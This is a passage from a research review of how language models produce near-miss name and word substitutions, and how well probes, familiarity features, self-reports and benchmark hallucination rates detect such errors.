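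Associated hallucinations are not necessarily near-miss substitutions. The model answers "Chicago" because of the city's link to Obama, and Chicago resembles Honolulu only in being a city. The researchers didn't compare the wrong names with the right ones, and some of the answers were dates. They also didn't check whether the model could give the right answer under other conditions, so these errors may include both slips and knowledge gaps. The errors may overlap with the high-certainty slips in *HACK*, but nobody has tested the same errors with both methods.

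Swaps between real people seem to follow associations. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two scientists' names in 2,925 questions. The models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what would happen if they simply preferred famous names. In one GPT setting, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. The paper concludes that a link between a name and a particular institution, award or field can override the detail in the question that rules the name out.

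### Probes that read the name as the model writes it

Probes that examine the answer itself give more favourable results. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to score every token of a long answer, using a layer about 95% of the way through the model. A name's score is the highest score among its tokens, because the error may lie in only one of them, as when only the last two digits are wrong in "born in 2002".

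Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each name, date and citation and labeled it according to whether the evidence supported it. A human checker agreed with 84% of 50 labels. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, this process found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

They also tried a stronger version of the probe that uses adapters, which are small sets of trained weights added to the model. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

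| Test | Token entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (medical answers, not used in training) | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematics, not used in training) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy scored slightly higher than the linear probe on TriviaQA (0.94 against 0.92). On long answers, the best probe caught only about 70% of unsupported items while wrongly flagging 10% of supported ones.

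Probes trained only on long answers scored within 0.05 of those trained on short ones when tested on short answers. On long answers, probes trained on short ones scored about 0.10 lower than those trained on long ones. A probe attached to one model usually scored only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on another model's text than on text from its own model.

A probe that judges another model's text can't rely on traces of how that model retrieved the name, because the model reading the text receives only the finished words. The probe works more like the comprehension monitor in Levelt's theory, which checks words by listening to them. Its success depends on which facts the reading model has learned. All the probes did worse on text from larger models, and Obeso and colleagues suggest this is because such text contains correct facts that a smaller model has never learned.

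According to the paper, the probes' main limitation is with errors that wrongly connect two real entities, because these contain no invented name to find. Most near-miss substitutions are errors of this kind. The paper's labels include some of them, because the labelling model sometimes marked a whole phrase when no single name was at fault, but the paper doesn't report a separate score for them.

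Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, which can pick up more complex patterns. The AUROC rose from 0.90 to 0.95 on LongFact and from 0.83 to 0.92 on TriviaQA, but fell from 0.96 to 0.95 on HealthBench. These figures should be treated with caution because the paper's accuracy column matches its AUROC column to four decimal places, although the two measure different things. On TriviaQA, only 39% of the tokens that the neural probe flagged were part of an error.

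Another approach predicts whether the model will answer correctly before it does so. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) had models complete statements about footballers, films, cities and songs, such as one naming the director of *Inception*. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt separated "known" facts from "forgotten" ones with an AUROC of about 0.90 in both Gemma 2 models. The probe was tested on individual facts, rather than on whether the model recognised a name. About half of the 3,669 entities had both known and forgotten facts.

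The probe's labels make it less relevant to near-misses than it sounds. A fact counted as known if more of the right answer's tokens were among the model's top 500 candidates than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary. If the model ranked "Mitterrand" first and the correct answer, "Macron", second, the fact would still count as known. The probe therefore predicts whether the right answer is anywhere near the top, so it can easily classify a fact as known when the model is about to give a similar but wrong name.

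The probe's accuracy also depended on the context. It was 82% on the original prompts and 79% after an unrelated sentence, but it fell to 65% when other facts about the same entity came first, as they would in a long answer about one person.

### Whether the mix of errors explains the disagreement

Cheang and colleagues' weak results and Obeso and colleagues' strong ones could both be right if their test sets contained different proportions of associated hallucinations. If 16% of errors are associated hallucinations, detected with an AUROC of 0.69, and the rest are detected with an AUROC of 0.93, the overall AUROC is about 0.89. That is close to Obeso and colleagues' 0.87 and 0.90 on LongFact, so those scores are compatible with poor detection of associated hallucinations.

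The TriviaQA figure of 0.98 is harder to explain this way. Even if the probe perfectly separated every other error from correct answers, associated hallucinations at 0.69 could make up only about 6% of the errors. Trivia questions tend to be about well-known subjects, where one would expect more of these hallucinations. It probably also matters that Obeso and colleagues used a much larger model, about 25,000 labelled answers instead of 2,000, and a probe that reads the name after the model has written it. Researchers could settle the question by applying the blocking test to the TriviaQA errors and scoring the two types separately.

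*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that probes transfer poorly to new kinds of questions because the hidden states often lack the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones. A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is missing, since a different type of probe, or one at another layer or position, might succeed. The failure of refusal training on associated hallucinations is somewhat stronger evidence because training can change the model itself, but this training used only 1,000 examples of such hallucinations.

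### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Some internal signals track whether a model recognises a name, which is different from whether its answer is right. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such signals with sparse autoencoders, which express a hidden state as a combination of a few directions, or features, chosen from thousands. They counted a player, film, city or song as known if Gemma 2 got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if the model got them all wrong. Across all four categories, some features in the middle layers were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones.

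These features influence whether the model answers. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions. It normally refused to answer questions about a fictional player, Wilson Brown, but strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about him. The unknown-name feature also reduced later heads' attention to the name, so it interferes with the second step of recall.

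Anthropic did similar work on its model Claude in 2025. According to Sify's *ai hallucinations are a lie heres what really happens inside chatgpt*, Claude has a "can't answer" circuit that works against its known-entity features. The researchers could make Claude confidently invent facts about a fictional person named Michael Batkin by suppressing the circuit and activating those features.

This suggests how a familiar-looking name could switch off a refusal. If a name activates the known-name features but the model has no relevant fact to read out, it answers anyway with whatever is most strongly associated. In *HalluLens* (2025), models asked about invented businesses and events refused least often when the setting was a place of middling frequency, neither obscure nor very well known. That would fit this explanation, but the test didn't examine the models' internal states, so the link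 to these features is a guess.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) shows that changing a model's familiarity signal alone can control whether it refuses to answer. Shifting Gemma-4-12B's hidden state along a single familiarity direction raised refusals on well-known names from 24% to 100%, or cut them on unknown names from 73% to zero. But a familiar name doesn't guarantee a right answer. In Bielik-11B, a Polish model, the familiarity signal rose steadily with popularity, yet the model still got 32% of answers wrong for the most popular tenth of Polish people and places.

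Refusal also depends on how developers trained the model. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that some models refuse to describe people they don't recognise, while others always write a confident biography, sometimes of the wrong person.

Ferrando and colleagues' paper includes a few examples of altered names. The unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the supposed Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", so resembling a famous name didn't make these pass as known. These are illustrations, and the paper doesn't report how often such altered names pass as known.

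A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, compared the model's answers for two people with different surnames. After "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model gave "basketball" a probability of 72.8%. With "Michael Batkin" instead, its top answer was "golf", at 12.1%. The post then added features active only for Jordan to the Batkin prompt. At normal strength, this raised "basketball" from 3.4% to 8.7%, but "golf" remained the top answer. A few features can determine whether a model attempts an answer, but the features added here didn't produce Jordan's sport as readily.

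All these alterations turn a real name into one that refers to nothing, or to nobody famous. Antazoline and naphazoline both exist, so an unknown-name feature should not activate for either one in a model that recognises both. Familiarity could still help if only one of the two names were obscure. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a familiarity signal separated well-known names from real but obscure ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00, so it doesn't merely detect made-up strings. It was much less informative about whether the answer was correct.

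Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that separate right answers from wrong ones when the model doesn't refuse. The best one in an earlier Gemma model separated them with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it activates on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

### Whether the right name is present when naming fails

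*Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) looked for traces of the right name by giving three small models descriptions of 200 common objects and asking them to name each object. The study compares this task to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person knows what something is but can't produce the word, but only as an analogy.

One test compared the hidden state after a description with the states produced by the object's name and by ten control names. The score is 1 if the right name is the closest match, 1/2 if it is second, and so on, so chance would average 0.27. The best middle layers scored between 0.73 and 0.91. In a second test, Cárdenas Piepereit copied the hidden states of a description into a prompt that had no description, and this made the right name far more probable. Both tests succeeded with each of the three models on each of the three types of description.

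Other checks gave weaker results. A method that has the model describe a hidden state in words performed close to chance. Copying only the last token's state halfway through the layers also had little effect, so the large effect there came from copying the states for the whole description.

The models sometimes failed to name an object but could still pick out its description. Cárdenas Piepereit matched these failures with successes of similar difficulty and asked whether a description and its paraphrase still produced similar hidden states. In Phi-3-mini, the hidden states were about as similar for failures as for successes. In SmolLM2, they were less similar for failures, but further checks did not confirm this difference. Qwen2-0.5B had only 15 pairs, too few to tell.

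A more direct comparison found less information about the name when naming failed. Copying the description raised the right name's probability by roughly 5 to 12 times less for failures than for successes, depending on the model. The similarity test showed no significant difference between the two. Some information about the name therefore seems to remain after a failure, and an internal check would need that information. But the study used ordinary nouns and small models, and it didn't examine the wrong names the models produced.

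For near-misses, the most useful comparison is with a closely related object. Halfway through the layers, copying an object's own description made its name about 2 to 47 times as probable as copying the related object's description did. The name was at least several hundred times as probable as when an unrelated object's description was copied. Much of the information in the hidden states at that point therefore narrows the answer to a category, and a much smaller part identifies the right member.

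That smaller part seems to move towards the end of the prompt. In Phi-3-mini, three quarters of the way through the layers, copying either object's whole description worked about equally well. Copying only the last token's state at that depth made the right name about 70 times as probable when the state came from the right object as when it came from the related one. In the two smaller models, the ratio was only about two. This fits the second step of recall, in which information moves to the last position. It also suggests that a probe meant to catch near-misses should read the last position in the later layers.

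## Whether models can report that they have the wrong word

People often notice that a word is missing before they can find it. Someone searching for "unilateralism" may think of "isolationism", reject it, guess that the right word starts with "u" and feel sure they would recognise it. Psychologists call this the tip-of-the-tongue state. If a model had a similar state and could report it, the model could mark a name as doubtful without anyone reading its probabilities or hidden states.

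### The tip of the tongue and the feeling of knowing

Roger Brown and David McNeill established the tip-of-the-tongue state experimentally in 1966 by asking people what they could report about a word while they were still searching for it. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in this state can reject wrong candidates, guess the first letter and often say roughly how long the word is. They also expect to recognise the word when they see it, and they are usually right.

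The feeling of knowing, which J. T. Hart studied in 1965, is a person's prediction that they will recognise an answer they can't recall. It is broader than the tip-of-the-tongue state. People often recognise a word they had failed to recall, usually without reporting that it had been on the tip of their tongue.

In 1966, Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone distinguished between words that are available, meaning stored in memory, and words that are accessible, meaning the person can produce them at that moment. A word on the tip of the tongue is available but not accessible. An error can be a slip if the correct word is available, but it is a knowledge gap if that word was never stored.

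### Words that models recognise but don't produce

Xia and colleagues tested whether models also have words that are available but not accessible. They collected 2,406 dictionary definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese, and asked six models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families to name the word each one describes. They reworded the definitions so that the models couldn't just complete a memorised entry. They also removed proper nouns, partly because people retrieve names differently from other words. The wrong answers are therefore ordinary words rather than swaps of one named entity for another.

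Each model had 21 attempts at each word, consisting of its most probable answer and 20 samples at a temperature of 1. A word counted as a failure only if none of these answers was acceptable. Even this demanding test can't show that a model would never produce the word, because a word with a 10% chance on each draw would still be missing from all 20 samples about 12% of the time.

The models failed on 15 to 29% of the English words and 57 to 72% of the Chinese words, which came from a harder set. They then chose from four options for each of the same definitions, with the options shown in four different orders. A word counted as recognised if the model chose it in at least three orders, and as unrecognised if the model chose it in at most one. Among the failures, recognised words outnumbered unrecognised ones by about 11 to 1 in English and 5 to 1 in Chinese.

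A model can pass a multiple-choice test by working out which option fits the definition, so recognizing the right word doesn't prove that the model had it available. To measure this effect, the researchers replaced the right word with a wrong one that roughly fitted. The models consistently chose the substitute for 29 to 41% of the English definitions. When the right word was restored, they chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than that.

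The ratio shrank under stricter tests, in which four of the models had to pick the word from three closely related alternatives and also define it correctly. Recognised words then outnumbered unrecognised ones by 3.9 to 1 in English, down from 10 to 1 for the same models, and by 1.7 to 1 in Chinese. Counting a word as unrecognised if it failed either test or gave an ambiguous result brought the Chinese ratio below 1.

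The models' recognition is also much better than people's in the closest comparison. In an earlier study of general knowledge, people picked the right answer from four options for 33.7% of the questions they had failed to answer, when guessing would give 25%. That study used different materials, and Xia and colleagues didn't test people on the definitions used in their own study. They therefore claim only that some words are available but not accessible to models, not that models have a tip-of-the-tongue state.

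### What one letter can bring out

In the clearest example, Qwen2.5-72B was asked for the word meaning a belief that countries should manage their international relations independently, without seeking input from others. It answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. Yet when given four options, it picked "unilateralism" regardless of their order. When told that the word began with "u", it produced "unilateralism" in all 20 samples. It never produced the word when it tried again without the letter or when it was given a wrong letter.

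In this error, one common noun replaces another with a similar meaning and the same ending.

The researchers repeated the experiment on all 5,178 failures they could classify as recognised or unrecognised, counting a word once for each model that failed on it. Because some failures would disappear with more attempts, they compared the hint with 20 further samples without a hint. The wrong-letter figures include one extra attempt, the model's most probable answer.

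| Condition | English words produced | Chinese words produced |
|---|---|---|
| Another 20 attempts, no hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

Giving the model the correct letter also helped with words it had failed to recognise. In English, it then produced 49% of those words, compared with 63% of the words it had recognised. Recognition is therefore a rough guide to whether the model can retrieve a word, and the words don't divide neatly into slips and knowledge gaps.

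The result has two possible explanations. The model may have already partly retrieved "unilateralism", so that the letter was enough to complete the retrieval. Or it may have used constrained search, going through words that begin with "u" until one fit the definition, as a crossword solver would. Constrained search requires only that the model has stored the word, not that the word was at all active when the model wrote "isolationism".

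Most of the controls don't distinguish between the two explanations. When the researchers gave the first letter of an invented word, the models produced that word in none of 1,600 English trials. But the prompt asked for a real word, so a search through real words would give the same result. A search would also explain why a wrong letter lowers accuracy, since a model that starts its answer with the wrong letter can't produce the target.

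A better test gives models the first letter of the target and of another word that fits the definition equally well, then compares how often they produce each word. A simple search for a fitting word should find both equally often. In English, the models produced the target in 62% of cases and the alternative in 33%, which favours retrieval. But the English test used 44 definitions, and the 95% range for the difference runs from 8 to 48 points. In Chinese, the two rates were almost the same (32% and 31%). The English difference could also arise if the target appeared alongside the definition's words more often than the alternative did in training.

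If the hint helps by narrowing a search, it should work better for letters that begin fewer words. It brought out 65% of the third of words with the fewest competitors and 56% of the third with the most. The trend is in the expected direction, but it could be due to chance.

If the model had partly retrieved "unilateralism" before the hint, its hidden states might contain a trace of the word, which a monitor could compare with "isolationism" to catch the error. If the model found the word only by searching after the hint, there may have been no such trace. Xia and colleagues note that telling these cases apart would require reading the word from the hidden states before giving the hint, which they didn't do.

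Asking a model to reason in writing also helps, and unlike a first-letter hint, it doesn't require the user to know part of the answer. The researchers told the models to think about the meaning, list a few candidate words and then answer. In five attempts, this recovered 35% of the English failures, compared with 4% for five attempts without the instruction. In Chinese, the figures were 7% and 1.5%. Many errors that remain after 21 short answers are therefore slips, because the model can correct them without new information.

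The study includes one small test on material other than dictionary words. Four models were given 300 questions (120 about capital cities, 90 about chemical elements and 90 multiplications). When given the correct first letter, the models produced only 2.0% of the answers they had recognised but not produced, barely more than with a wrong letter (1.3%). This is probably weak evidence about names, because many of the failures were probably multiplications. Each model failed on about 100 of the 300 questions, and models of this size know most capitals. Whether a first letter would lead a model to correct "Pacific Ocean" to "Indian Ocean" remains untested.

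### What the models report about their own failures

Xia and colleagues also let the models report the state directly. A model could answer with the word, reply "TOT" if it felt it knew the word but couldn't retrieve it, or reply "DK" if it didn't know it. In the "unilateralism" example, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" again. When the researchers rejected that answer and offered the same three replies, the model said it didn't know the word, although it had picked "unilateralism" from the multiple-choice options all four times.

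The study used an odds ratio to test whether the reports were related to recognition. Suppose a model replies "TOT" for 50 of 100 recognised words and 20 of 100 unrecognised ones. The odds of a "TOT" reply are 50 to 50, or 1, for the recognised words and 20 to 80, or 0.25, for the unrecognised ones, so the odds ratio is 4. If the reports were unrelated to recognition, the ratio would be 1. The measured ratio was 1.06, with a 95% range of 0.75 to 1.50, which is consistent with a weak relationship but not a strong one.

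How often a model reports a tip-of-the-tongue (TOT) state seems to depend on its family and on how the request is worded. In a wider test of 14 models on the 1,503 English definitions, Gemma-3-27B replied "TOT" 4 times and Mistral-7B 1,468 times. The number of words they recognised but couldn't produce differed much less, at 364 for Gemma and 521 for Mistral. Llama-3.1-70B replied "TOT" only 10 times when asked in a new conversation. When the researchers asked after rejecting its wrong answer, it replied "TOT" for 78% of the words it recognised but couldn't produce.

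Asking in a new conversation causes a further problem, which the researchers call referent drift. A model that had correctly produced "adventure" was asked in a new conversation for the first letter of the word being defined. It answered "E" because the definition now led it to "escapade". Even for words they could name, models gave the right first letter only 34 to 46% of the time in a new conversation. A model asked there how certain it is may likewise report its certainty about a different word. Asking in the original conversation avoids this problem, but the odds ratio of 1.06 comes from that method, so drift doesn't explain why the reports failed.

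### Ratings compared with computed signals

The tip-of-the-tongue test concerns what kind of failure occurred, but a user more often needs to know whether the model failed at all. Xia and colleagues compared several signals that can help with this, using the smallest and largest models of each family in both languages. The table gives the range of AUROCs for separating words the models named from those they didn't.

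| Signal | How it is obtained | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate entropy | spread of 20 sampled answers | 0.73–0.81 |
| P(True) | probability the model gives to its own answer being correct | 0.72–0.84 |
| Probe | hidden states, before any answer | 0.58–0.72 |
| Probability of "Yes" | question whether it would recognise the word | 0.52–0.70 |
| Written rating | number from 0 to 100 for the same question | 0.50–0.59 |

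The written rating did little better than chance, even when the researchers told the models to use the whole scale and avoid round numbers. The models still used only 3 to 19 different values, whereas P(True) took hundreds. Xia and colleagues therefore advise developers to find doubtful names by measuring signals inside the model rather than asking it.

That advice is sound for these models, but the comparison is slightly biased against the rating. The model rated whether it could pick the word from four options, which it could do for most of the words it failed to name. Even perfectly accurate ratings would therefore be high for most failures as well as successes, making them a poor guide to naming. The probability of "Yes" measures nearly the same thing and did somewhat better, which suggests that some information is lost when the model writes a number. The models were not asked to write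 down how sure they were of the answer they had just given.

P(True) is closer to that question, and it also involves asking the model. Researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and measure the probability the model assigns to it being correct. The useful part is that probability, which doesn't appear in a chat window and which many commercial services don't provide.

Candidate entropy, like semantic entropy, misses errors that a model repeats every time. When the right word was "unilateralism", all 20 samples were "isolationism", so the entropy was zero. The researchers didn't score how close each wrong word was to the right one, so the overall AUROC doesn't show how many such near-misses candidate entropy catches.

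The probe succeeds partly because some words are hard for every model. A signal that detects hard words will predict failures without revealing anything about the particular model. A simple predictor based on each word's frequency, length, number of tokens and source list had an AUROC of about 0.60 in English and 0.74 in Chinese, where it beat every probe. The failure rate of the other five models on the same word was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. Xia and colleagues therefore regard the probe as a practical warning signal, not as evidence that a model monitors its own retrieval.

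None of the signals reliably showed whether the model would recognise a failed word. The comparison included only 18 to 41 unrecognised English words per model, so it could have missed a modest difference.

### Checking a sentence that contains the wrong name

A model can also look for the error after it has written the sentence. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida, 2025) tested this on errors that closely resemble swaps between real entities. The researchers had a model rewrite 26,803 sentences about facts such as birthplaces, replacing one term in each with a false but plausible one. For example, the model changed a sentence calling the musician Paul Mounsey Scottish to one calling him Irish. They then asked the same model whether each sentence contained misinformation.

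| Model | Swaps caught, direct answer | Swaps caught, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.9% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23.3% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.4% | 68.5% |

Reasoning helped because the model wrote out what it had learned about each part of the sentence before judging it. It also increased GPT-3.5 Turbo's false alarms from about 4% of true sentences to about 11%, based on the published precision figures. That increase is worth accepting when half the sentences are false, as they were here. If only 5% were false, about four in five of the model's warnings after reasoning would be mistaken.

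Detection was best on subjects about which the model probably had the most information. GPT-3.5 Turbo with reasoning detected over 80% of the swaps in statements about geography and companies, but under 40% in those about people and entertainment. It also detected more swaps when the entities' Wikipedia pages had more views. So the check works least well for obscure people, about whom a model is also likely to make more errors.

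These models are long out of date, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The larger problem is that the errors were deliberate. A model that writes "Ireland" on request may have "Scotland" readily available, which makes the swap easier to catch than one made because "Ireland" scored higher. Kadotani and colleagues tried to show that the planted errors are realistic by hiding the replaced words and having the model fill them in. It produced the planted error 3.2% of the time, compared with 0.8% expected by chance, so it didn't make that error in about 97% of cases.

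### Errors a model would express doubt about if invited

Models express doubt about some real errors more readily than others. Kim and colleagues devised a rewording test that sorts errors into three groups. Semantic illusions are errors that at least one rewording corrects. Confabulations are errors that no rewording corrects and about which the model never expresses doubt. Expressed uncertainty covers errors that no rewording corrects but about which the model expresses doubt at least once. They used this test to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors, with trivia and other factual questions put to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

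They argue that the field has not clearly distinguished confident errors from expressed doubt. Of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, only 32 defined it as a confident or plausible error. They surveyed 24 first authors of such papers, and 23 thought hallucination and uncertainty should be distinguished, but only 4 had done so in their own work.

Seven of the methods detect errors by estimating the model's uncertainty. The table gives the average share of each type of error that these seven missed. "With invitation" means one of the instructions used to sort the errors allowed the model to say "I don't know".

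| Type of error | Missed, without invitation | Missed, with invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 36% | 36% |
| Confabulation | 34% | 50% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 23% | 31% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that such methods mostly measure uncertainty the model has already expressed. The figures support a weaker claim, that the methods detect errors with expressed uncertainty more often than other errors. Without the invitation, expressed uncertainty accounts for 2% of all errors, so it can make up only about 2% of what the detectors flag. With the invitation, it accounts for 32% of all errors and about a third of flagged errors. In both cases, roughly 60% of flagged errors are semantic illusions, because those are the most common type of error.

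The label "expressed uncertainty" is also broader than it seems. A question gets the label if the model expressed doubt even once, under any of the conditions. The detectors, however, worked only from the original question, without the invitation. The model may have answered that question flatly and wrongly and expressed doubt only under another instruction, so in many of these cases there may have been no words of doubt for a detector to pick up.

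If so, the invitation didn't change the answers that the detectors examined. It moved most confabulations into the uncertain group and left 4% of errors about which the model never expressed doubt. The detectors missed half of these. This result is more interesting than the paper's headline one because it suggests that the errors about which a model expresses no doubt, even when invited to, are also the ones that other uncertainty signals tend to miss. The result is tentative because miss rates for this group varied widely across the seven methods, with a standard deviation of 34 points. Miss rates also ignore false alarms, so a method that flagged every answer would have a miss rate of zero.

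Semantic illusions matter most for near-miss substitutions, because the model can produce the target under another wording. The detectors missed about 36% of these illusions with or without the invitation, but the illusions were easier to correct than the confabulations. Uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the illusions they had flagged, but only 2 to 4% of the confabulations. Methods that provide outside facts corrected only about 20% of the confabulations, even though those facts should in principle have supplied the missing knowledge.

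Methods that look for uncertainty in the model's words did best on the uncertain group and worst on confabulations, but this finding rests on only two methods, one of which also uses internal states. Methods that use internal states did better on confabulations than on illusions. This agrees with the probe experiments described earlier, in which hidden states revealed a lack of knowledge much more clearly than they revealed a wrong answer based on a strong association.

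Kim and colleagues also asked models to give a confidence score from 0 to 100% with each answer, on about 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 4,300 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Models from several families gave high scores to their wrong answers. The scores were close to zero only when the model had declined to answer, which a reader could see without a score. High scores on wrong answers show poor calibration, but they don't show how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

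### How often current models guess

The experiments so far mostly used small or older models. The best public evidence on leading models concerns a simpler kind of self-report, whether a model declines to answer when it would otherwise be wrong. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined.

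Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. If it answers 59% of the other 400 incorrectly and declines the rest, it gives 236 wrong answers, which is about 28% of all the answers it gives. If it answers only 4% of them incorrectly, it gives 16 wrong answers, which is under 3%. Two models with identical knowledge can therefore differ greatly in how far a user can trust a name they give.

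The leading models do differ by about this much. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in factual knowledge, but that model's hallucination rate at maximum effort was 59%. In the firm's October results, the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Evidently, a model that knows a lot can still guess when it doesn't know the answer.

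The rate can also change quickly from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, at maximum effort, it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy. The later rise to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to interpret because Artificial Analysis changed the test in October, removing questions that had become too easy. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* describes a drop of 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and its successor.

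Such large drops suggest that developers can train models to decline more often when they would be wrong, but they don't show that the models have become better at rating individual answers. Training can change how a model names things without improving its reports. Xia and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-14B with a version trained further to reason step by step. The further-trained version failed to name 12% of English words, compared with 25% for the original, but its tip-of-the-tongue reports still didn't distinguish the words it recognised from those it didn't.

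A low rate isn't always a sign of self-knowledge either, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. Artificial Analysis found in September that MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the test, 1%. It is a very small model and probably declined nearly every question.

The rate sets an upper limit on how many near-miss errors can reach the user, because it includes every wrong name, whether it came from a slip or a knowledge gap. In the example, a rate of 4% means that at most 16 of the 1,000 answers could be near-miss substitutions. At 59% the limit is 236, and we can't tell from the rate how many of those wrong answers were close to the right one.
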